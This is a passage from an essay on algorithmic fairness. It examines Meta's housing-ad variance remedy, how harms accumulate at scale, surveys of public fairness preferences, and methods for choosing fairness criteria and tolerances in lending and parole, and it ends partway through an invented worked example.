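adding up the differences across groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce the difference. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

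Targets that the Justice Department announced in January 2023 limited the variance to 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing ads, and by estimated race for 81.0%. These figures are a public example of a tolerance for a form of demographic parity. Error rates would have been hard to use instead, because nobody can observe which of the people who never saw an ad would have answered it.

### What Meta's remedy cost

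After the settlement, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility but was "a question of will". In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy by running the same ads with and without it. They ran 36 pairs, giving each ad a budget of $20 for one day. They could not legitimately run a housing ad without the remedy, so they used ads for products such as insurance, education and hair care, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing so that the remedy would apply to it.

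The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

However, the ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Imana and colleagues expected Meta to show the hair-care ad mainly to Black women. In four of six comparisons for that ad, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, so it narrowed the gap between them partly by giving both less access.

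Some of this loss seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. They did not compare the split campaigns with ordinary delivery, so the experiment does not show whether equalizing delivery this way reduces reach. The budgets were also tiny, and the audiences all came from North Carolina.

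The settlement's measure has other weaknesses. It counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have equal delivery by sex. It also counts a small campaign as much as a huge one. Using about 33,000 political ads as a guide, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta missed the race target only on the largest 19% of campaigns, about 79% of all views would fall outside the limit. They had no evidence that Meta did this. An independent reviewer checks Meta's compliance, but relies on data that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs.

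Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have done much less. When the hair-care ad had a housing label, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any label. These figures come from only one ad and three audiences, but they suggest that Meta tolerated larger gaps where the settlement did not bind it. Stakes do not easily explain the difference, since a job can matter as much as a home.

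Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta is probably no longer bound by the targets, and neither side appears to have announced whether the system is still running. Federal policy has meanwhile moved away from such cases. In a notice of April 6, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) withdrew its 2024 guidance on digital advertising for housing and credit, effective September 2025 (Orrick, 2026). In January, HUD had also proposed repealing its rules on disparate impact. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, explains that courts would then have to decide disparate impact claims without the agency's regulations. The proposal would leave in place the ban on intentional discrimination, the other half of the case against Meta.

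The case also shows that "recommender" is too broad a category for judging stakes, because the same system delivers both golf ads and housing ads. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off personalised delivery for ads about housing, jobs and credit, while keeping it for entertainment and shopping. The rules would then be stricter or looser depending on what each ad offers, which seems necessary if stakes should determine how strict they are.

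### A billion one-cent harms

Most people who aren't shown a housing ad lose nothing, so the average harm may be tiny. But large platforms make billions of such decisions. A one-cent harm repeated a billion times adds up to $10 million, the same as 1,000 harms of $10,000. If only total harm matters, a film recommendation service could have higher stakes than a small court.

For some purposes, total harm is the right figure. An engineer deciding whether to make a $2 million repair should count all $10 million of harm it would prevent. And a company that quietly takes a cent from each of a billion customers has still taken $10 million.

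The total is less useful for comparing how seriously people are harmed. Nobody notices a missing cent, but losing $10,000 can make someone lose their home. If losing $10,000 is two million times as bad as losing a cent, rather than one million times, the thousand large losses are twice as bad overall. Some people would refuse to add the harms. They would compare individual complaints instead, and none of the billion people who lost a cent has one nearly as serious as that of someone who lost $10,000. But this view handles repeated harms poorly, because a platform could impose another one-cent harm on everyone every minute without any single decision seeming worth objecting to.

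Unlike missed film suggestions, missed housing ads can also cause large individual losses even when the average harm is one cent. Suppose each missed ad has a one-in-a-million chance of costing someone $10,000 because they would have found a much cheaper home. The expected harm is one cent per ad. After a billion missed ads, about 1,000 people have lost $10,000 each, although nobody can identify them. Even someone who refuses to add up trivial harms should object to losses of that size.

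Small errors can also become serious when they repeatedly affect the same people. The total in every row of this table is $10 million.

| People who share a billion errors | Errors per person | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 cent |
| 10 million | 100 | $1 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | $10,000 |

In the last row, the billion small harms add up to the thousand large ones. Sellers are more likely than viewers to be harmed this way, because a popular marketplace may rank the same shop millions of times. If the system ranks a shop too low, fewer people also see it and click on it, and the lack of clicks may keep its ranking low.

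Repetition also spreads the effect of a gap in error rates across a whole group. Suppose a court wrongly detains 20% of harmless defendants in group A and 21% in group B. If each defendant faces one decision, the gap affects about one in every 100 harmless defendants in group B. Suppose instead that a recommender makes 10,000 suggestions to each user, and 20% are poor for group A and 21% for group B. If the errors are independent, more than 99% of group B will get more poor suggestions than the average member of group A, typically about 100 more. If each poor suggestion costs a user one cent, the extra loss is only about a dollar per person. But if the suggestions are job vacancies, one of those 100 errors could make someone miss out on a career.

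None of this by itself makes equal error rates worthwhile, because the cost of equalizing them adds up too. If closing a gap makes each of a billion suggestions a cent worse, users lose $10 million. As in the earlier scaling argument, multiplying the number of suggestions doesn't change the best tolerance for a gap. But if the harm builds up on a few sellers while the cost of helping them is spread across millions of viewers, the harm may grow faster than the cost as the system makes more decisions. The tolerance should then shrink, even though no single decision has become more serious. An auditor would need to follow the same sellers over time to detect this, since the error rate per suggestion is the same whether a thousand sellers bear the errors or a billion people do.

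## What the public prefers as stakes rise

Ruf and colleagues advise insisting on equal error rates for bail but not for films. Most of the surveys that come closest to testing whether the public shares this view have found either that people choosing between algorithms give up less accuracy for equality as the stakes rise, or that the stakes make no difference.

### Accuracy against equality

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) ran the first direct test in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They described three algorithms to online workers and asked which was the most morally desirable. The last two columns below apply the algorithms' accuracy figures to 1,000 people, half of them women.

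| Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Mistakes among 500 women | Mistakes among 500 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 89% | 99% | 55 | 5 |
| 91% | 90% | 92% | 50 | 40 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 70 | 70 |

In the medical version, the algorithm predicted either skin cancer, where a mistake could shorten a patient's life, or the severity of flu, where a mistake could mean up to two weeks of bad symptoms. In the criminal justice version, judges would use the predictions to set either jail time or bail. In both versions, higher stakes moved people towards accuracy and away from equality, as the researchers had predicted.

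The survey treated bail as the low-stakes case, whereas Ruf and colleagues use it as an example of high stakes. A defendant who cannot pay bail stays in jail, so the criminal justice version compared two serious decisions, though a bail amount may seem minor next to a prison sentence. Only the flu question had nearly trivial stakes.

The scaling argument showed that a tolerance should shrink only if the harm of a gap grows faster than the utility at risk. These participants seem to have thought that the harm of mistakes grows faster. But the equal algorithm was worse for both groups. It made 15 more mistakes among women and 65 more among men than the most accurate one did, so someone could reject it without putting men's interests ahead of women's. Only the 91% algorithm reduced mistakes among women, and the reduction was just five in 500 women. The question was also about accuracy, which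 combines false positives and false negatives, so the answers provide little evidence of how people would trade safety for equal false positive rates.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave Americans a similar choice in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, a study with 777 participants. Each participant considered one decision: a prison sentence, a health insurance premium, a mortgage rate or a job application. Of the four systems on offer, the most accurate strongly favoured one group, while the least biased favoured no group but gave "highly incorrect" results. The other two fell in between.

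| Decision | Chose one of the two more accurate options | Chose the most accurate and most biased option |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 80% | 45% |
| Health insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgage | 75% | 43% |
| Job application | 68% | 37% |

The differences between scenarios were not statistically significant. Only some participants answered this question, since the others got a different set of trade-offs. If the sample split evenly, about 100 people answered it for each decision, too few to reliably detect a difference of several percentage points. All four decisions were also high-stakes, so the results cannot show whether people would choose differently for low-stakes choices such as films.

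The favoured group was brunettes, and courts and banks have no history of mistreating people for having blonde hair. Someone who would let a system favour brunettes might object strongly if it favoured white defendants. Bosri and colleagues chose the word "favour" to make participants less likely to give the answer they thought they should. Some participants then reasoned that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, which is a doubtful distinction when people compete for the same job. Others accepted the bias because the system would at least be right about everyone else.

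"Highly incorrect" also describes a much larger loss of accuracy than most researchers have measured. In the Broward County simulation, equal false positive rates raised violent crime by 7%, and in four public programmes equality reduced precision by less than one percentage point. A person who refuses to make a court's predictions highly incorrect might still accept either of those losses.

Context did change the answers when participants chose between fairness and privacy. They had to weigh bias against the risk that an employee could work out whose sensitive data had trained the system. Fairness came first for 76% of those considering job applications and 63% of those considering prison sentences, but for only 46% in insurance and 40% in mortgages. This order does not follow the stakes, and may reflect the kind of information at risk, which was a criminal record in the job scenario and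 mental health problems in the insurance one. Several participants thought an employer should know about a criminal record anyway.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people considered fairness more important when stakes were high. This is compatible with the findings on accuracy, since people may care more about both fairness and accuracy when a decision is serious. Asking people how much fairness matters does not show how much accuracy they would give up for it.

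Meyer and colleagues also used a much wider range of stakes, from airline seat upgrades to detecting tumours, and had 199 people rate the tasks in advance. They then told 358 others that two equally good models would disagree about some cases, so a person's result could depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Learning this did not significantly lower their overall ratings of the system's fairness, whether the stakes were high or low, but the stakes did affect how they wanted to settle the disagreements. The study concerned arbitrary decisions, however, rather than gaps between groups.

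### Which inequality people object to

People may also disagree about what should be equal. In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the race, sex and actual outcome of ten imaginary people, along with predictions from two equally accurate algorithms, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, a program picked the next pair of algorithms to best reveal which fairness criterion the participant was following, up to 20 pairs.

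Demographic parity matched the answers of 80% of the 100 people who judged crime predictions and 73% of the 100 who judged skin cancer predictions. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most answers for crime and equal accuracy to match the most for cancer. Equal false negative rates matched the answers of only 4% of participants for crime and none for cancer.

This is weaker evidence against error-rate parity than it seems. The main experiment did not include equal false positive rates, the criterion at issue in the COMPAS dispute. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with it, they could not confidently match most participants to any criterion. Demographic parity was also easier to judge. With only ten people on the screen, one or two cases can determine a group's error rate, but it is easy to see when an algorithm has flagged only Black women. To make the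 other criteria easier, the researchers calculated them for 20 further participants in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 for crime, but only nine for cancer.

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, got a different result for bail. They gave each of 502 online workers two imperfect models, based partly on ProPublica's figures. In one comparison, participants chose between these:

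| | Accuracy in the two racial groups | False positive rates in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 61% and 61% | 45% and 24% |
| Equal false positive rates | 79% and 53% | 35% and 35% |

People tended to prefer the model with equal false positive rates, which supports ProPublica's side of the dispute. However, if the groups are the same size, that model is also more accurate overall (66% against 61%), so some participants may have chosen it for that reason. In every trade-off that Harrison and colleagues tested, including this one, a sizeable minority strongly preferred the less popular model. For most of the trade-offs, people preferred a human judge to either model.

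In another version of the view that stakes should decide, people want to equalise whichever mistake does the most harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this with 213 Americans and three unfamiliar uses of AI: deciding which patients need intensive care, recognising hospital staff by their faces, and spotting fraudulent rent payments.

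On a scale from 0 to 2, participants rated the harm of wrongly withholding intensive care from a patient at 1.9 and of wrongly providing it at 1.1. They also thought it much worse for the face scanner to let in an intruder than to lock out a nurse. If participants in the intensive care scenario had wanted to equalise the worse mistake across racial groups, they should have tended to choose a model whose decisions to turn patients away were wrong equally often in each group. They showed no clear tendency to do so. Across the three scenarios, the correlations between ratings of harm and choice of model ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

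Haider and colleagues compared models by the share of their decisions that were wrong, which is closer to predictive parity than to equal error rates. A direct test of error-rate parity might give a different result. Still, their findings suggest that the public does not already follow the rule in *Aequitas*, which selects the error to compare based on whom it hurts.

### What moves opinion more than the stakes

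The reason for an accuracy gap between groups seems to matter a good deal to whether people consider it fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, about a cancer test for two races. When participants didn't know how accurate a model could be for each race separately, they preferred equal accuracy. But when they learned that separate models reached, say, 88% for one race and 78% for the other, they tended to rate a combined system that kept this gap as fairest.

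Participants often rated the system with unequal accuracy above one that was 88% accurate for both races, even though the equal system would have helped one race without reducing accuracy for the other. Perhaps they did not believe such a system was possible, or thought the original figures reflected what each group was due. The preference was weaker when the race with worse results also had much less training data, which suggests that people are less willing to accept a gap they can blame on poor data. In cancer, a high-stakes case, a few facts about the cause of the gap were enough to reverse the preference for equality.

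Preferences also vary by country. For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries and analysed responses from the 1,533 who understood the criteria reasonably well. The most popular choice was equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, equalized odds in China, and selecting the same number of people from each group in France. The scenarios were hiring, a staff award and a student art prize. Which scenario people considered had little effect on their choice of criterion, even though losing a job offer is usually worse than missing a prize. Most research cannot detect national differences like these. In the systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 23 of the 39 studies took place only in the United States.

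In a study of 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of chart can change how fair people think a machine learning predictor is (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*). A court that asked the public how much inequality it would tolerate could get different answers depending on how it charted the same numbers.

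People disagree most about treating groups differently, which is usually necessary to equalise error rates. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on hiring and bail with 1,193 people. Participants of all political views and races approved of an algorithm that ignored group membership and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised people when candidates or defendants were otherwise similar. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail, racial minorities and the racial majority split in the same way.

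These participants were divided over something similar to a court setting a higher risk cut-off for Black defendants to lower their false positive rate. People may therefore like the idea of equal false positive rates but still object to how a court achieves them.

### Whose preferences should count

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the right criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given setting. They reason that the decisions affect people's lives, so the public should have a say in how institutions make them. Choosing a criterion also involves value judgements, over which computer scientists have no special authority. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), a survey about loans, claims only that public attitudes are a useful input to a conversation between technologists and ethicists. *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, a study of how Americans would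 allocate services, warns against treating fairness perceptions as a solution for creating fair models.

Relying on survey preferences calls for the most caution when the stakes are highest. People surveyed about film recommendations are also the ones who will get the bad suggestions, but most people surveyed about bail will never be defendants. If most of them belong to the racial majority, they are deciding how many mistakes a minority should bear. The argument that a biased system is at least right about everyone else appeals to the majority it is right about, which is partly why protections against discrimination exist.

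Public attitudes can also depend on race in ways that are hard to defend or even interpret. In the loan survey, as Harrison and colleagues describe it, participants divided $50,000 between two applicants. They rated giving all of it to the applicant more likely to repay as fairer than an even split only when that applicant was Black. Participants may have been trying to make up for past discrimination, or they may have had other reasons, and a bank could not simply turn this preference into a rule.

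But ignoring public opinion does not by itself protect minorities, since the officials and engineers who would decide instead may be no more representative. These decision-makers also can't assume that minorities want parity. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020) points out that the groups a system affects most may not prefer the constraints that designers impose for their benefit. In the crime experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, demographic parity matched the choices of 72% of non-white participants and 82% of white ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

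Opinions can also change once people discuss the question. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) surveyed students before and after a class on the COMPAS dispute. Students gave their views on removing racial disparities even if this might increase crime or put more low-risk defendants in jail. People's views after discussing such harms seem a better guide than their first reactions.

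Another option is to give each group's opinion equal weight. Suppose 70% of 80 majority respondents prefer the more accurate system, but 30% of 20 minority respondents do. The more accurate system wins a simple vote by 62 to 38, but weighting the two groups equally produces a tie. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) tested a similar idea in content moderation, where opinions differed by race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Combining models trained separately on each group's judgements worked better for people at different intersections of these groups than a single model that counted every judgement equally.

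Someone still has to decide which groups to consult separately. Lima and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in their experiments to participants' different ideas about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been systematically unjust did not change their opinions of the algorithms.

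## Procedures for choosing a criterion by risk

Banks and public agencies must choose a fairness criterion even when the public disagrees, and several organisations have published methods for choosing one. Some are questionnaires that lead to a metric. Others turn an official's view of how bad each mistake is into a number that a model can use. Users of every method still have to make a contested judgement, sometimes in a step that looks purely technical.

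### Fairness trees

A fairness tree is a flow chart of questions about a decision that leads to a fairness metric. The *Aequitas* team designed one with policymakers after early users complained that the toolkit had too many metrics and no guidance on which to use. Users say whether anyone will act on the predictions and whether the action will help or hurt people. Their answers determine whether they compare false negatives or false positives.

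Anyone choosing a criterion must also choose a denominator. For a programme that helps people, the false negative rate can be replaced by the false omission rate, which is the share of people left out who needed help. *Aequitas* describes a programme in a large American city that could help 150 of about 400,000 people avoid reoffending. Its developers thought false negative rates unsuitable for such a small programme and compared false omission rates instead. These were 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, a ratio of 1.6. That is well above 1.25, the upper limit for a tolerance of 0.8.

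The programme could hardly have changed that result, because when nearly everyone is left out, the false omission rate is almost the same as the group's base rate. By the audit's figures, the data included roughly 90,000 Black people. If the city had given all 150 places to Black people who would otherwise have reoffended, their false omission rate would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The tree led to a metric that mostly measured differences in reoffending rather than how the city chose whom to help.

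It can also be unclear whether an action helps or hurts. Another audit in *Aequitas* covers a system that identifies police officers at risk of misconduct so that they can receive counselling, extra training or other programmes. An officer might welcome this or see it as a mark against them, and the auditors compared both kinds of error.

The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit, adapted the *Aequitas* tree into three questions.

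| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What do you consider fair? | equal representation, or a focus on wrong predictions or on correct ones |
| Whose outcome concerns you most? | qualified or unqualified people, receiving or not receiving the opportunity |
| Does the final decision depend heavily on the model? | yes or no |

In the guide's example, an employer cares most about correct predictions and about qualified candidates getting the job. A person reviews each case, so the employer answers "no" to the last question. The tree then leads to equal opportunity, which compares the share of qualified candidates in each group who get an offer.

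The answer to the last question determines the denominator. "No" leads to a comparison among people who are actually qualified, so "yes" presumably leads to one among people the model selects. For COMPAS, the answer would be "no", because a judge makes the decision, and the tree would recommend comparing error rates, as ProPublica did. If the score alone decided who went to jail, the tree would recommend comparing predictive values, as Northpointe did. It is hard to see why, since a harmless defendant has, if anything, more reason to care about the false positive rate when no judge can overrule the score.

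The guide also swaps the definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate. It describes the false positive rate as the share of mistakes among people who have the outcome, and the false negative rate as the share among people who don't. An auditor who followed these definitions could choose the right metric by name and then calculate the wrong one.

A simpler approach matches the criterion to what happens after the prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. These recommendations take some account of the stakes, but they do not specify how to equalise the rates. In the book's example, two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the cut-off for the second group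 is lowered until its false positive rate rises to match the first group's 26.9%. If this were a detention decision, more harmless people in the second group would be jailed and nobody in the first would benefit.

Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* adds a step before the tree, in which users list the groups a system might harm and how it might harm them. This makes it harder to pick a metric without thinking about the people affected, but someone still has to decide which harms matter most.

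### Asking officials for a cost ratio

A cost ratio is more precise than "help" or "hurt", and officials have to choose its value. The criminologist Richard Berk worked with Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department, which supervised about 50,000 people and wanted to know which of them might kill someone. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes how they obtained the ratio.

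Researchers asked officials how serious each mistake would be. Failing to identify a future killer seemed very serious. A false alarm did not seem especially troubling, because it would mainly mean closer supervision and more services, which the person might need anyway. When pressed for a number, the officials generally agreed that missing a future killer was about 10 times as serious as a false alarm. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes the same comparison, between a death and an assignment to a more intensive unit than necessary.

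Berk and colleagues then built the ratio into a random forest, a model that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random sample of past cases. Only about 1% of people under supervision faced a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years, so a model that treats both errors alike would flag almost no one. A standard logistic regression flagged two people out of 30,000. The researchers changed the mix of cases in each sample to make the trees more likely to predict such a charge. They adjusted the mix by trial and error until there were about ten false positives for every false negative.

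| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with murder or attempted murder | 137 | 185 |
| Not charged | 1,764 | 27,914 |

The model made 9.5 false positives for every false negative, close to the officials' target. But making ten times as many false positives is not the same as counting each false negative ten times as heavily. If a false positive counts as 1 and a false negative as 10, the errors in the table total 1,764 + 1,850 = 3,614. Flagging nobody would have missed all 322 people who were charged, for a total of 3,220, so by the officials' stated ratio the department would have done better without the model.

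Elkan's formula leads to the same concern. A ratio of 10 to 1 implies a cut-off of about 9%, but only 7% of the people flagged were later charged. At that rate, the model is worth using only if missing a killer is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials may well have believed this, since they thought false alarms did little harm and expected many of the people flagged to commit other serious crimes. They were also content with results for ratios from 7 to 12, which suggests 10 was a rough figure.

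The department later chose a much lower ratio for a different forecast. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) describes a model that sorts people on probation into three levels of risk. The highest level is for those likely to commit a serious crime such as murder, rape or aggravated assault. The department weighted a false negative 2.6 times as heavily as a false positive in this model.

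Moral views and the department's capacity both influenced the model. After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, officials decided that about 15% of people on probation should be classed as high risk. Fixing that share largely fixes the cut-off, and therefore the cost ratio it implies. If the department had hired more officers, it could have flagged more people, and false positives would have seemed less serious even though they did the same harm to the people supervised.

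Geoffrey Barnes, who helped build the model, told the institute that an agency's leaders must set the balance of errors because they have to live with the consequences. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to statisticians. It is also a reason to consult people on probation and victims of crime, who live with the consequences too.

Parole decisions need more than one ratio if a board distinguishes between types of crime. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates forecasts that Pennsylvania's parole board used as advice. Each prisoner received one of three predictions: no arrest, arrest for a non-violent crime, or arrest for a violent crime. A forecast could therefore be wrong in six ways. Releasing someone who then commits a robbery is worse if the board expected no crime than if it expected a theft and planned close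 supervision.

After the board began using the forecasts, the odds of an arrest for a violent crime, compared with no arrest, fell by about a third among people released at their first hearing, and the odds for non-violent crimes fell by about a fifth. The board released 62% of prisoners at that hearing when it had no forecast and 58% when it had one. Berk compared people released before and after the change, and thinks discussions about the forecasts may also have made board members more careful, in which case some of the benefit came from talking about the different kinds of mistake.

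### Inferring the weights from choices

People find it hard to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed crime, and may find it easier to choose between two systems. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, show how to work out someone's weights from such choices. With two groups and two kinds of error, they assume that the person wants to minimise

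(1 − λ) × (*a*₁ × FPR + *a*₂ × FNR) + λ × (*b*₁ × gap in FPR + *b*₂ × gap in FNR).

The *a* weights measure how bad each error is overall, and the *b* weights measure how bad it is for groups to have different rates of that error. The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much equality matters relative to accuracy.

The method begins with systems that treat both groups identically, so that only the *a* weights matter. Suppose one system has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, and a second has a false positive rate of 10%. An official prefers the second system if its false negative rate is 40% but the first if it is 60%. The official next compares the two with the second system's false negative rate set to 50%, halfway between. If the official finds them equally good, 10 percentage points of false positives are as bad as 20 percentage points of false negatives, so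 *a*₁ is twice *a*₂.

Further choices between systems show how much an official values equality. Suppose two groups have the same number of harmless people, and false negative rates are the same for both groups under either system. One system has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The other has rates of 10% and 26%, which average 18%. An official who finds the systems equally good considers a 16-point gap between the groups as bad as a two-point increase in the overall false positive rate.

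Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the method recovers the weights even if some answers are inconsistent, and that the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of weights. However, some of the comparisons they use to find the *b* weights involve a system that puts everyone in one group into the same class. A parole official, for example, would have to judge a system that denied parole to every member of a group, and the answer might reveal little about how the official views a gap of five points.

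The formula also assumes that each additional point of inequality is equally bad, so it cannot describe an official who ignores gaps below five points and strongly objects to larger ones. The method does not determine whose choices to use. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that an internet company could show different systems to different users and treat higher engagement as a preference. That would reveal which system keeps people on the site, but users could prefer a system without knowing that it treats another group badly.

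### Tolerance bands

An official who cares only about large gaps may prefer a tolerance band. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping false negative rates within a limit τ of each other:

minimise Σ α × FNRᵢ × *W*ᵢ, subject to |FNRᵢ − FNRⱼ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups.

Here α is the cost of a false negative and *W*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population. A band makes it easier to find a workable rule than exact equality does, and usually allows greater accuracy.

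As written, however, the formula has an absurd solution, which is to flag everyone. That produces no false negatives in any group, so the total and every gap are zero. The formula needs a second term, β × FPRᵢ × *W*ᵢ, for the cost of false positives. Wu and colleagues include that term when they describe the standard approach but leave it out of their own.

A court would also have to check which mistake the band limits. In their credit example, Wu and colleagues use the lending papers' labels, so a wrongful refusal is a false negative. If a parole board treats reoffending as the positive outcome and copies the formula, it will limit differences between groups in how often it releases people who reoffend, but the gap in needless imprisonment could be as large as before.

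Wu and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. The formula treats a gap the same whichever group it favours, but whoever sets the band probably knows which group that will be. If Black applicants are wrongly refused more often, a five-point limit can let the lender keep disadvantaging them by up to five points. If the lender instead aims for a wrongful-refusal rate five points lower for Black applicants than for others, critics will call it affirmative action.

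Small groups also make measured error rates unreliable. Suppose two groups each contain 100 harmless people, and the underlying false positive rate is 20% in both. The measured rates will differ by more than five points about a third of the time by chance. Wu and colleagues point out that combining race, sex, religion and other traits can produce over a thousand subgroups. With 1,000 subgroups there are almost 500,000 pairs to compare, so an auditor would find many violations even if the system treated everyone alike.

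### Points or proportions

Wu and colleagues suggest that predicted reoffending rates might differ by no more than "5 percent" between racial groups. That could mean five percentage points, which would allow rates of 20% and 25%, or 5% of the rate itself, which would allow 20% and 21%.

The choice matters most when errors are rare. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of false positive rates of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. The difference is only one point, but a harmless Black defendant is twice as likely to be flagged. The two measures are linked by

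relative gap = difference / larger rate.

Because a rate cannot exceed 100%, the relative gap is always at least as large as the difference. A limit on the relative gap therefore also limits the difference, but a small difference can correspond to a large relative gap. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless an application gives a particular reason to use differences. When they asked five teams of researchers why they had chosen one of the two measures, all five had used differences because earlier papers did.

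Ratios also have a weakness, because they depend on how an auditor describes the same facts. If two groups have false positive rates of 2% and 1%, the shares of harmless people correctly cleared are 98% and 99%. The difference is one percentage point either way, but the ratio is 0.5 for false positives and 0.99 for correct clearances, so a tool could fail a four-fifths test on the first measure and easily pass it on the second.

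Differences also reflect the amount of harm more closely than ratios do, which is why the four-fifths rule gave odd results when applied to false positive rates. An agency could use a ratio to decide when to investigate possible bias and a difference to judge how much harm the gap causes. If it sets only one limit, it should at least state the unit.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, an approach similar to choosing a fairness criterion by the stakes. It bans some uses, including using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out film recommendation but includes assessing people's creditworthiness and, for authorities that enforce criminal law or carry out sentences, assessing the risk of reoffending.

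The Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion for high-risk systems, such as equal error rates or calibration, or set a tolerance. It requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent them. It also requires risk management, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. Lenders that use credit scoring and public bodies that use high-risk systems must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights, including which groups the system could harm.

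The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. A lender or parole authority therefore probably does not have to meet them yet.

California has a narrower law on bail. Senate Bill 36, passed in 2019, requires pretrial agencies that use a risk tool to validate it at least every three years. The agencies must measure its accuracy and any "disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity. The law does not specify which measure to use, so an agency could apparently report either the error rates that ProPublica used or the predictive values that Northpointe preferred.

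### One set of numbers, two decisions

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A lender and a parole board each assess two groups of 1,000 people and arrive at identical risk estimates. The lender is estimating the chance of default, while the board is estimating the chance that a prisoner released a year early will commit a violent crime during that year.

| Estimated risk | Group A | Group B |
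|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 500 |
| 25% | 100 | 400 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |

**Choosing the error.** A wrongful refusal hurts the applicant or the prisoner, so the *Aequitas* tree leads both institutions to compare false positives. The AI Verify tree may lead them to different measures. If the lender's model decides automatically, the lender would compare the share of refusals that are mistaken. The board makes its own decisions, so it would compare false positive rates.

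The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The board decides that one violent crime is as bad as four needless years in prison. Elkan's formula gives both a cut-off of 20% because the ratio is the same, even though a year in prison is far worse than a refused loan.

**Measuring the gap.** At that cut-off, the false positive rate is 14% in group A and 42% in group B. The share of refusals that are mistaken is 63% in group A and 70% in group B. From the same data, the lender could therefore report a gap of about 8 points and the board a gap of 28.

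The next table shows the main rules to choose from. "Wrongly refused" means borrowers who would have repaid but were denied a loan, or prisoners who would not have committed a violent crime but were denied release. "Wrongly approved" means borrowers who default or released prisoners who commit a violent crime.

| Rule | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Lender's profit |
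|---|---|---|---|---|---|
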